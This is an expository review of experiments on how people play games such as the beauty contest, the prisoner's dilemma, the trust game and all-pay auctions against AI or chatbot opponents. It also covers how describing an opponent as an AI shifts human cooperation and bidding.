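Every student who chose a number below 50 won the full £3, so choosing 49 paid as much as choosing zero. Students who kept the number they had chosen against people usually won too. Six students expected the models to reason their way to zero. They won £3 each because the models did not, and would have received £1 each if the models had.

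Zero won here because there were only two chatbots and they gave the same answer. Barak and Costa-Gomes don't make the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a person faces m opponents who all choose the same number y, which is above zero. If the person chooses zero, the average is my/(m + 1) and the target is

t = 2my / (3(m + 1))

Zero is closer to the target than y is when t is less than half of y. Dividing both sides by y gives

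2m / (3(m + 1)) < 1/2

which simplifies to 4m < 3m + 3, or m < 3. Zero therefore wins against one or two identical opponents, ties with three and loses to four or more. The number they choose makes no difference as long as it is above zero.

| Opponents, all at 50 | Target if the person chooses zero | Result of choosing zero | Whole numbers that win outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | Wins | 0 to 49 |
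| 2 | 22.2 | Wins | 0 to 49 |
| 3 | 25.0 | Ties | 1 to 49 |
| 4 | 26.7 | Loses | 5 to 49 |
| 7 | 29.2 | Loses | 11 to 49 |

When both opponents choose the same number, the contest works like the two-player game, in which the lower number always wins. If the person chooses x and both opponents choose y, the target is (2x + 4y)/9. This is below the midpoint between x and y, (4.5x + 4.5y)/9, so the target is always closer to the lower number. A person who is sure that the chatbots will give the same answer can therefore choose zero without any opinion about how rational they are. Zero wins if the chatbots choose any higher number. If they also choose zero, all three players share the prize, and the person would have lost with any other number.

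The belief that the chatbots will answer alike is a weaker reason to choose zero than this may suggest. A person who expects both to choose about 50 could pick 10 or 30 and win just as surely as with zero. Zero has an advantage only if the person thinks the chatbots' shared number might be very low.

The two answers don't have to be exactly equal. Let a be the lower and b the higher of the opponents' numbers. If the person chooses zero, the target is 2(a + b)/9. Zero wins if this is less than a/2, which simplifies to

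a > 0.8b

If a player chooses zero against 45 and 50, the target is 21.1. Zero misses by 21.1 and 45 by 23.9, so zero wins. Against 40 and 50, zero ties with 40. Against 33 and 50, the target is 18.4, which is closer to 33 than to zero, so 33 wins.

Two people's numbers will often be too far apart for zero to win. In the level-k model, each level's number is two thirds of the one before, so zero always loses to two opponents who are one level apart. Someone who thinks two chatbots are more alike than two strangers could therefore sensibly choose zero against the chatbots and a positive number against the strangers, even if the chatbots seem no cleverer.

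None of the eleven students gave this as a reason, although the one who expected the models to cooperate with each other came close. It may not have affected the result. But choices in a group of three can't show which of the two beliefs a player held, because zero is a best response both to two perfect reasoners who play the equilibrium and to two copies of the same mediocre reasoner.

A game with eight players could show whether people expect the chatbots to play the equilibrium. Zero is still the best choice against seven chatbots that do, but the best choice against seven that all choose 50 is about 32. The eleven students would all have lost against seven chatbots that chose 50.

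### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published that larger version or a direct replication. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* appeared in May 2025 and was still in its first version in January 2026. Barak and Costa-Gomes call for experiments with newer models and with hundreds or thousands of AI players. Newer models would probably be harder to beat, since later research has found that language models choose closer to the equilibrium than people do.

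The experiment closest to Barak and Costa-Gomes's is reported in Di Cagno and Lin (2025), *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?* It gave some participants in a four-stage beauty contest an adviser built from ChatGPT and the level-k model. People who competed against these advised players overestimated what the AI could do and reasoned at higher levels themselves. This agrees in direction with Barak and Costa-Gomes's result, and in both experiments people expected too much of the AI. But the opponents here were people who could follow or ignore the advice, so participants may have been thinking about how another person would use a clever adviser, which is harder than predicting what the adviser would choose.

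A much larger experiment found almost no reaction to AI opponents. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players simultaneously divide a fixed budget among several battlefields. Here the players were candidates who each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. Each plan played one match against every other plan. The first tournament had about 200 human entrants, the second added a small number of plans from language models, and the third had as many plans from models as from people. The entrants knew the mix of opponents in each tournament and could submit a different plan for each.

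The human entries changed very little across the three tournaments. A popular type of plan gives more than 11 trips to each of five states and fewer to the other four. It made up 55 percent of the human entries in the first tournament, 50 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people mainly responded to the rules of the game and treated language models much like human competitors.

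Another explanation is that believing an opponent to be clever doesn't help a player decide how to change their strategy in Colonel Blotto. In the beauty contest, a player who expects the others to reason better knows to choose a lower number. In Colonel Blotto, no single plan is the equilibrium choice because players have to randomise to avoid being predictable, and entrants still face that problem when told that half of their opponents are machines.

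Entrants also had little to gain from changing their plans between tournaments. Plans with five strong states did best in all three, finishing 34, 41 and 44 points ahead of nearly equal splits after Dagaev and colleagues adjusted for differences between entrants. The main prizes were popular-science books, and a new plan meant choosing nine new numbers. Many entrants may have decided that one good plan would work in all three tournaments.

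The same tournaments offer some support for the idea that language models give similar answers. In the third tournament, 85 percent of the numbers in the models' plans ended in 0, 1 or 2, compared with 61 percent of those in people's plans. Forty-three percent of the models' numbers ended in 1, probably because 11 is the nearest whole number to a ninth of 100. The plans came from 26 models by more than ten developers, so the similarity isn't only due to repeated answers from one model.

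## What people do when they expect an AI to cooperate

Four of the eleven students who chose zero against ChatGPT and Claude explained that they expected the chatbots to cooperate. This belief is about what the chatbots are trying to achieve, not how many steps they can reason, so it doesn't correspond to a level in the level-k model. Depending on the game, it can give a player a reason to cooperate, to take advantage of the opponent, or to do what the player would have done anyway.

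### How the best response depends on the game

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the two players meet only once. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used a version in which both players get 70 points if they both cooperate and 30 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. For a player who thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability q, the average earnings are

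cooperating: 70q

defecting: 100q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 70q

Defecting earns 30 points more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both players defect in the only equilibrium. A player who believes that an AI will cooperate still earns the most by defecting, but expects to earn 100 points instead of the 30 they would get if the AI also defected. The belief can also change the choice of someone who is willing to cooperate as long as the other player does.

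In a weakest-link game, the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone gets from a joint project. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, gave each of four players 20 hours. A player keeps one coin for every hour not spent on the project, and the project pays every player 1.6 coins for each hour put in by whoever did the least. If a player puts in e hours and the lowest number in the group is m, the player earns

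20 − e + 1.6m

Each player earns 32 coins if all four put in 20 hours, and 20 coins if nobody puts in any. A player who puts in 20 hours while someone else puts in none earns nothing. The best response is to match the lowest number of hours among the other three, so any effort level is an equilibrium if all four choose it. Knowing that the others are rational doesn't help a player choose among these equilibria, but knowing that they are cooperative does, because it makes high effort safe.

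Suppose each of the other three will put in either 20 hours or none. Putting in 20 is worthwhile if the chance that all three also put in 20 is above 20/32, or 62.5 percent. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 85.5 percent likely to put in 20. If they are copies of one AI that always give the same answer, each needs to be only just over 62.5 percent likely to do so.

In the beauty contest, two AIs might both choose 50 to try for a three-way tie, which would split the £3 prize equally. The person would get £1 by also choosing 50, but the whole £3 by choosing a lower number. The same is true of any shared number above zero, so only a tie at zero is stable.

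A tie in the beauty contest also creates no joint gain, because the game pays out £3 whatever the players choose. Three equally good players would win £1 each on average without any agreement, so sharing the prize can at most remove the risk of getting nothing. In contrast, cooperation raises the two players' total from 60 to 140 points in the prisoner's dilemma, and the group's total from 80 to 128 coins in the weakest-link game.

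### Taking advantage of a cooperative AI

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, reports that studies have repeatedly found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. Researchers call this the machine penalty. Karpus and colleagues tested two explanations. People may protect themselves because they expect machines to be selfish, or they may feel free to exploit machines that they expect to cooperate.

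To distinguish these, the researchers recorded what people predicted as well as what they chose. About 1,000 people took part in the first four experiments, each playing a single game online for two cents a point. They faced either another participant or an AI, which they were told was being developed to reason similarly to humans. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

The prisoner's dilemma was one of four games. In the trust game, the first player can either end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player.

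Chicken is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection gives both players nothing and a player who cooperates alone still gets 20. Defecting therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the opponent is more than 40 percent likely to cooperate. The stag hunt is a two-player weakest-link game. Both players get 100 if they cooperate, a defector always gets 50, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

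| Game | Partner | Expected the partner to cooperate | Cooperated | Cooperated, among those who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | Person | 79% | 75% | 80% |
| | AI | 83% | 34% | 35% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Person | 59% | 49% | 71% |
| | AI | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| Chicken | Person | 67% | 69% | 73% |
| | AI | 70% | 56% | 57% |
| Stag hunt | Person | 78% | 86% | 98% |
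| | AI | 79% | 80% | 91% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from another person, but were less willing to return it. The trust game shows this most clearly, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated and doesn't have to predict it. Two thirds of second players took the 100 points instead of cooperating when the first player was an AI, compared with a quarter when it was a person.

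The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and chicken is weaker. Karpus and colleagues tested only for a fall in cooperation. If they had tested for a change in either direction, both results would have been just short of statistical significance.

The stag hunt results make it unlikely that people were simply trying to beat the AI. A player who defects against a cooperative AI scores 50 points to its zero, but would have scored 50 more by cooperating. Few people who expected the AI to cooperate defected. Karpus and colleagues attribute the small drop in cooperation, from 98 to 91 percent, to people being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

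In the prisoner's dilemma, 64 percent of people made the equilibrium choice against the AI and 51 percent did against a person. The predictions suggest that this was mostly because people cared less about what the AI earned, rather than because they considered it more rational. When a game also gives players a chance to be kind, more equilibrium play against an AI is therefore only weak evidence that people believe it is rational.

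### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions. It compared their results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games for the earlier study.

| Cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
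| Trust, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Expectations don't explain why the Japanese participants treated the AI better than the Americans did. Across both games, 57 percent of the Japanese participants and 63 percent of the Americans expected the AI to cooperate, so the Japanese participants were, if anything, less optimistic.

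Among participants in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61 percent cooperated with the AI and 69 percent with a person. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the experiment had only a 23 percent chance of detecting one of that size, so it doesn't rule out exploitation in Japan. The evidence that people exploit AI less in Japan than in the United States is stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference between the two countries isn't statistically significant.

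Guilt may be part of the explanation. After seeing the result, players rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative person rated their guilt 1.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for those who had exploited an AI. Japanese players who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, and those who had exploited a person reported similar guilt.

These ratings come only from people who defected, so they leave out anyone whom guilt stopped. In the American trust game, this makes the result more convincing. Only a quarter of second players exploited a person, and they were presumably the ones least troubled by doing so, yet they reported more guilt than the much larger group who exploited the AI.

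Guilt that people report afterwards may not have guided their choice. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people in Japan may worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may more readily imagine a person who benefits from the machine's success.

### Who gets the machine's earnings

The AI's points in these experiments went to nobody, which gives even a considerate player a reason to defect. In the trust game, each player gets 70 points if the second player cooperates. If the second player defects, they get 100 and the first player gets nothing. Defecting therefore lowers the total that people earn from 140 to 100 when the first player is a person, but raises it from 70 to 100 when the first player is an AI. Someone who cares equally about all people, and not at all about machines, would cooperate with the person and exploit the AI. Players may have felt little guilt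 about exploiting the AI because nobody had lost anything.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) varied whether a person received the AI's earnings. They recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka to bargain over 100 points in each of ten rounds. A third of them bargained with each other and a third with GPT-5.4, whose points were worthless. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but half the time a participant's pay came from the points an AI had earned against somebody else.

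The game has the same three stages as the $5 bargaining game that Johnson, Camerer and colleagues ran with robots, but each refusal cuts the value of the first player's points to 60 percent of what it was and the second player's to 40 percent. All 100 points would be worth 36 to the first player in the final stage, so the second player has to offer 60 in the middle stage, when 60 points are also worth 36 to the first player. The second player keeps the other 40, worth 16 to them, so the equilibrium opening offer is 16.

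People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI. They offered an equal split in 27 of 130 cases against people and 9 of 130 against the AI. The average offer to people was nearly 26 points above the equilibrium offer, and playing against the AI reduced that gap by only 3.5 points. Fu and colleagues had asked participants to predict opening offers, and the predictions did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that people were less generous to the AI for reasons other than expecting it to be less generous, although an opening offer also depends on what the other side is likely to accept.

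These participants were in Japan too, so it is too simple to say that people there treat machines like people. But the games differ in that the AI in the trust game has already taken a risk for the second player's benefit, whereas the person making the opening offer in Osaka had no favour to return.

When another participant might receive the AI's earnings, the average opening offer barely changed, at 38.3. But people accepted 98 percent of the AI's unequal offers (those below 50), compared with 86 percent when its points were worthless. Refusing an offer could now cost another participant money.

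Fu and colleagues suggest that opening offers didn't change because the first player's strong bargaining position outweighed any extra concern for the recipient. The rule may also have been easy to overlook. Participants learned only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, and had to infer that their decisions could affect someone else's pay in the same way. Many said the rule had little influence on them.

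People still sometimes give up points to refuse a machine's unequal offer. When the AI's points were worthless, participants refused 14 percent of its unequal opening offers, about the same as the 15 percent they refused from people. They refused 18 opening offers from this AI, and each time they then proposed a split that would have given them less than the offer they had refused. People may resent unfair treatment by a machine even if they feel little duty to be fair to it.

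If people cooperate less because a machine's earnings help nobody, adding other people to the group should weaken the effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 online participants in groups of three people and one computer program, presented to them as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone decided how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members, so a player got back 0.375 of each token they contributed.

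Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, and the data rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. Participants predicted their groups' contributions accurately under both labels. They saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had done. Withholding tokens to spite it would also have hurt the two other people in the group. Mutzner and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people believed all their partners were machines and cooperated less.

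### When the AI can retaliate

In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, LMU Munich's press release about the 2021 experiments, the senior researcher Ophelia Deroy predicts that people will exploit a robot once they realise it will cooperate no matter what. In a repeated game, though, an AI can cooperate at first and stop if its partner defects.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested how people play against such an AI. Their 234 participants each played seven matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, the players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another, so the expected length of a match was five rounds.

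| What the AI does | Average earnings from always cooperating | Average earnings from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 185 |
| Cooperates until the person defects, then always defects | 150 | 105 |

A player who expects the AI to cooperate also needs to know how it will respond to a defection. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the person's previous move. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 105 points on average, 30 percent less than cooperating.

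Without any communication, people cooperated in only 49 percent of rounds, and 40 percent of people were best described as defecting throughout. Cooperation broke down in 64 percent of matches, and the person was almost always the first to defect. Mutual cooperation rose with experience, from 34 percent of rounds in the first three matches to 52 percent in the last three.

People cooperated in 84 percent of rounds when they could exchange messages with the AI before each match, and in 85 percent when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated 76 percent of the time, so there was no sign that people cooperated less because their partner was a machine. Cooperation was about 8 points higher with the AI overall and 3 points higher in the last three matches.

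Anwar and Georgalos didn't measure beliefs, so it isn't clear why the messages helped. People may have become more confident that the AI would cooperate, or may have felt bound by a promise. They also had a selfish reason to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos's counts imply that the AI threatened to punish defection in about 95 percent of the chats before a match, and someone who believed the threat would expect to earn 105 points by always defecting instead of 185.

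In the cases that Anwar and Georgalos could check, players who said they would cooperate if the other side did kept their word at least 94 percent of the time. But these figures combine the people's statements with the AI's, so they don't show how often the people kept their word.

The comparisons also mix students from two universities. The participants who chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played it without chat and those who played other people were at Birmingham. A difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain the 35-point rise in cooperation, but it could explain the gap of about 8 points between AI and human partners. And because no pairs of people played without chat, we can't tell how much of the low cooperation without chat was specific to playing a machine.

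### When other people may be using AI

People may also face human partners who take advice from an AI. Atella-Suri and Kube studied this with participants from the University of Bonn who weren't allowed to use AI themselves. They told 81 of them that no one in their group was allowed to use AI, and the other 80 that some members might be using it to help them decide.

Participants first played a public goods game, in which each had 20 tokens, and then the weakest-link game. Each token contributed to the public good paid 0.4 coins to each of the four group members, 1.6 in total, but left the contributor 0.6 coins worse off than keeping it. After choosing, participants estimated what the others would do on average and what the others would consider appropriate.

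| Average, out of 20 | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | | |
| Own contribution | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Expected from others | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| What others would consider appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| **Weakest-link game** | | |
| Own effort | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Expected from others | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| What others would consider appropriate | 10.1 | 9.0 |

Contributions fell by 22 percent and effort by 18 percent, apparently for different reasons. In the public goods game, people expected the others to contribute almost as much as before, but thought the others' standards were lower. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. People seem to have contributed less because they felt less obliged to.

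In the weakest-link game, people expected about two hours less from the others and put in about two hours less themselves. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked people how much effort they would put in for each possible lowest effort among the others, the two groups gave almost the same answers. People seem to have been just as willing to match the others, but less confident about what the others would do. But they gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choices.

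Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that effort would rise, because an AI adviser should find that everyone does best at 20 hours. To see what advice group members might get, they gave two chatbots the problem 100 times each. Gemini 3 Fast recommended the full 20 hours in 95 runs, while ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero in 81. If three members followed Gemini's usual advice and the fourth followed ChatGPT's, the first three would earn nothing and the fourth would keep 20 coins.

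## How the description of an AI opponent changes human play

Experimenters have described their AI opponents in different ways. Barak and Costa-Gomes called theirs "advanced language models", Karpus and colleagues told people that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, and others wrote little more than "AI". If the wording affects how people play, some of the behavior attributed to facing a machine in these experiments may be due to the instructions.

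### What people assume when they hear only "AI"

People tend to assume that an AI decides by reason, even when they are told nothing else about it. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people judged how either a typical person or a typical AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person. On a single scale, rating reason higher means rating feeling lower, so another 101 people rated the two separately. Subtracting the reason rating from the feeling rating gave −5.78 for the AI and 1.68 for the person, on a range from −8 (all reason) to 8 (all feeling).

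People can't work out what number to choose in a beauty contest just from believing that the AI is rational, because a rational AI could either always choose zero or adapt to its opponents.

In a third experiment, 626 participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $1 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. All participants played second and saw the same offer of 10 cents. Of those who thought it came from an AI, 49.2 percent accepted, compared with 37.5 percent of those who thought it came from a person. The first group also rated the proposer as more driven by reason, and this rating statistically accounted for the difference in acceptance. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* concludes that believing an AI to be rational makes people decide more rationally themselves.

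However, the belief can't have given them a strategic reason to accept, because the offer had already been made and 10 cents is more than nothing whoever proposed it. More likely, the label changed how people felt about the offer. They may expect less fairness from a machine, or see no point in punishing one, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out such explanations. Participants also rated the proposer after deciding, so some may have adjusted their rating to fit their decision. The experiment therefore shows that the word "AI" can move people towards the equilibrium choice in a game where they don't have to predict anything. It doesn't show that the word has this effect in a beauty contest, where players have to predict each other's choices.

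### An auction in which both bidders pay

People told that their opponent is an AI usually do face one, so a change in their behaviour may come from the description or from how the machine plays. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated these two causes with 1,395 participants from the United Kingdom, who formed 1,033 pairs.

Each pair played 30 rounds of a live online auction, bidding for a prize of 100 points in each round. Either player could click at any time, even while leading, to raise their own bid to 5 points above the current highest bid. The round ended when the player who was behind gave up or did nothing for ten seconds. Both players then paid their own last bid, but only the higher bidder got the prize.

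Under these rules, bids can rise far above the value of the prize. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 points by giving up. Bidding 105 and winning loses only 5, so carrying on looks better, but the opponent then faces the same choice. Even if a round closes at 50 with the loser at 45, the two players together gain only 5 points, because their bids total 95 and the prize is worth 100. The median pair's average closing price was 50, and 14.2 percent of pairs averaged more than 100.

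Participants earned a penny for every 5 points and received no bonus if their final balance was negative. A player with a large negative balance could therefore keep bidding without losing any money. This may help explain the most extreme prices, and it is another reason to look at the typical pair, as Ferraz and Houf do by estimating effects on the median.

The opponent was another participant or one of two AIs. Both AIs learned from about 104,000 actions by 206 pairs of people and waited about as long as a person would before bidding. One imitated typical human play. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well, and participants read that it was an "AI trained to play optimally". This was true of its training, but it did not play especially well, and its median balance after 30 rounds was −85 points. Nobody seems to have worked out the equilibrium of this repeated auction,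 so a lower price can't be read as a step towards equilibrium the way a lower number in a beauty contest can.

### How the design isolates the description

Ferraz and Houf distinguish an information effect, like the one in the chatbot beauty contest, from an opponent effect, which comes from how the opponent actually plays. They measured both by combining nine descriptions with three kinds of opponent. Everything participants read was true, so some combinations had to stay empty. When a description named two possible opponents with an even chance of each, those odds were accurate too. The table gives the number of pairs in each combination.

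| What participants read about the opponent | Faced a person | Faced the imitating AI | Faced the optimising AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| A human | 206 | – | – |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | – | 52 | – |
| An AI trained to play optimally | – | – | 55 |
| A human or the imitating AI | 28 | 59 | – |
| A human or the optimising AI | 27 | – | 59 |
| The imitating or the optimising AI | – | 54 | 55 |
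| A human or an AI | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| An AI | – | 55 | 53 |

People who faced the optimising AI had read six different descriptions, so comparing them shows what the wording did while the opponent stayed the same. People who read only "an opponent" faced all three kinds, so comparing them shows what the opponent did while the wording stayed the same. A regression combines all such comparisons:

price = α + β × (AI faced) + γ × (opponents mentioned) + ε

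Here α is the median price, 56.2, when participants faced a person described only as "an opponent". The two β terms, one for each AI, measure the opponent effect. The four γ terms measure the information effects of mentioning a human, the imitating AI, the optimising AI, or an AI without further detail. The last term, ε, covers all other differences between pairs.

| | Change in the median price, in points | 95% confidence interval |
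|---|---|---|
| **Information effects** | | |
| A human was or might be the opponent | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| An optimising AI was or might be | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| An imitating AI was or might be | +0.3 | includes zero |
| "An AI" was or might be | −3.2 | includes zero |
| **Opponent effects** | | |
| Faced the imitating AI | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Faced the optimising AI | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

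Suppose a participant reads that the opponent is either a human or an AI trained to play optimally, and then faces the AI. The predicted price is 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8. If the opponent is human instead, the −9.3 term drops out and the prediction is 54.1. This calculation assumes that mentioning a human adds 6.7 points whether the opponent is described as certainly human or as having an even chance of being human, and whether the participant actually faces a human or the AI.

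Describing the same opponent as an optimising AI rather than a human changed the price by about 15 points, or 15 percent of the 100-point prize.

### What the bare "AI" label did

The word "AI" on its own had no detectable effect. Ferraz and Houf infer that the content of a description matters, rather than whether the opponent is human or a machine. The null result for the imitating AI supports this, since participants knew it was a machine but had no reason to expect it to play especially well.

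The experiment doesn't establish that the two labels work differently. Based on the reported p-value of 0.28, the effect of the bare label could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 9 points to a rise of nearly 3. That range just includes the 8.8-point fall for the optimising AI.

The effect of −3.2 also depends on the baseline, which was the description "an opponent". Many people in an online study may assume that an unnamed opponent is a machine. The same estimates imply that "an AI" lowers the price by about 10 points relative to reading that the opponent might be human. Most earlier experiments also compared an AI with a person, so the null result for the bare label doesn't contradict them.

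### Why the descriptions may have worked

The descriptions seem to have changed how often people raised their own bid while already in the lead. Participants who read that a human might be the opponent made about one extra bid per round, worth 5 points, while those who read about an optimising AI made about one fewer. Raises made while leading accounted for the increase and for most of the decrease. Neither description clearly changed how often people answered a bid that had put them behind.

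An unforced raise costs the leader money, but it may persuade the opponent to give up. Ferraz and Houf suggest that an opponent who might be human stirs up competitive feelings, while a machine that plays optimally makes such pressure look futile. Anyone who thought it futile was wrong about these AIs, which never gave up when only one step behind. A participant could therefore win a round against them only by raising again while ahead.

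There was little sign that players gave up sooner when behind, although they should have if they expected the optimising AI to hold out for longer. The effects also varied from round to round without a clear pattern, whereas expectations based on a description should matter most in the early rounds, before people have seen much of the opponent.

Ferraz and Houf waited until after the last round to ask people whether they had faced a human or an AI, so people's beliefs during the auction are unknown. By then, 78 percent thought they had faced an AI, including 61 percent of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human. Either the description of a human affected the play of people who didn't believe it, or they believed it at first and changed their minds. Because "human" and "AI" were the only possible answers, the responses also don't show whether people who read about an AI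 trained to play optimally considered it more rational than any other AI.

A more basic weakness is that everyone in a session read the same description, so differences between sessions could be mistaken for effects of the wording. All three sessions that mentioned an optimising AI took place between 19 and 22 March 2026, while six of the other nine took place at least two weeks earlier. More than a third of the pairs who read about a possible human came from the first session. Recruitment and pay were identical throughout, which makes large differences between sessions unlikely, but the confidence intervals treat every pair as independent and don't account for any such differences.

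Players in the auction watch each other bid, while players in a beauty contest choose simultaneously. In a beauty contest, the description may be a player's only information about the opponent, so it could affect play more. But the player also has to use the description to choose a number, and many people can't do the reasoning this takes. In the auction, a player who has become more cautious only has to click less often.

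Descriptions of the AI that lowered prices didn't help the players cooperate. Both players finished with a positive balance in 14.9 percent of human pairs, some of which took turns winning at low prices, but in only 5.1 percent of pairs with an AI. Reading about an optimising AI reduced the chance of this outcome by a further 4.6 percentage points.

### Machines that people take for humans

Experimenters who deceive participants can test the combinations of actual and described opponent that Ferraz and Houf had to leave out. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. The experimenters told about half of each group that they were playing the other type of opponent. The bot used a learning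 algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

Across all descriptions of the partner, people cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with the bot and 41 percent with other people. They cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought the partner was a bot. A bot that people believed was human therefore drew more cooperation than a real human, mainly because cooperation between people declined over time. The bot lost this advantage when people knew it was a bot.

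The label made no significant difference in the first round, when it was all people knew about their partner. A difference appeared in the second and third rounds, whether the partner had previously cooperated or defected. This fits Karpus and colleagues' finding that people expect an AI to cooperate but are less willing to cooperate in return.

The label also changed how the partner played, so the gap in later rounds isn't purely an effect of what people were told. S++ gradually lowered its target payoff when people defected, and lowered it further when they knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The AIs in the auction responded to bids but didn't learn from the participant, so their strategy stayed the same under every description.

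Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by telling another 190 people that the partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people did better if they treated it like a human. This advice made practically no difference.

### Machines that may or may not be there

People may also know that an AI could be involved without knowing whether it is. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which an early version of ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. ChatGPT took over at random in some versions of the experiment, and in others the other player could choose to delegate to it. Participants in the transparent versions gave two answers, one in case the other player decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

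| | Other player decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other side (trust game) | 74% | 62% |
| Returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated (stag hunt) | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular option (matching game) | 69% | 60% |
| Offered, out of 10 (ultimatum game) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 (ultimatum game) | 4.12 | 4.17 |

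ChatGPT's earnings went to the person it was playing for, so the lack of a human recipient doesn't explain why people were less generous. In questionnaires, they reported caring less about equality when the AI decided, and they considered it slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than a human.

Some of the players' doubts about ChatGPT were mistaken. It always cooperated in the stag hunt, so players earned 8 if they cooperated too and 5 if they defected. Doubt was justified in the matching game, where the two players each named one of five planets and earned more if they chose the same one. ChatGPT rarely named the planet that most people did, though a player who knew this still wouldn't have known which planet to name instead.

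In Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game, people demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* found the opposite, with people accepting less from an AI. The experiments differ in several ways. Dvorak and colleagues asked participants to set a minimum in advance, and ChatGPT was acting for a real person, whereas participants in the other study responded to an actual offer of 10 cents. Still, describing an opponent as an AI doesn't reliably bring people closer to the equilibrium, even within one game.

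When the other player could secretly delegate to an AI, participants made a single choice without knowing whether the person or the AI had decided. They expected delegation to be common, and players did delegate 41 percent of these decisions. Yet participants behaved much as they did towards a human. Dvorak and colleagues had predicted that secrecy would lower an index of how far people's choices raised payoffs, but the index was 0.71 under secrecy and 0.69 when people knew they faced a human.

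This suggests that people can behave as if they faced a human merely because they might be facing one, as the regression in the auction experiment assumes. But participants also had to answer different questions in the transparent and secret versions. People who have to give one answer for a human and another for ChatGPT may feel that the two should differ. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that cooperation fell even when each participant saw only one label, so this feeling can't explain the whole pattern, though it may have enlarged the differences in the table.

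### What people learn without a description

People can also respond to differences between machines without being told about them. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 students in Trento play 200 rounds of a game with two options for each player. All the students were told only that their opponent was a computer algorithm designed to adapt to their choices. In one block of 100 rounds, the algorithm responded to how often the student had picked each option. In the other, it also took into account how its own past choices affected the student's next move.

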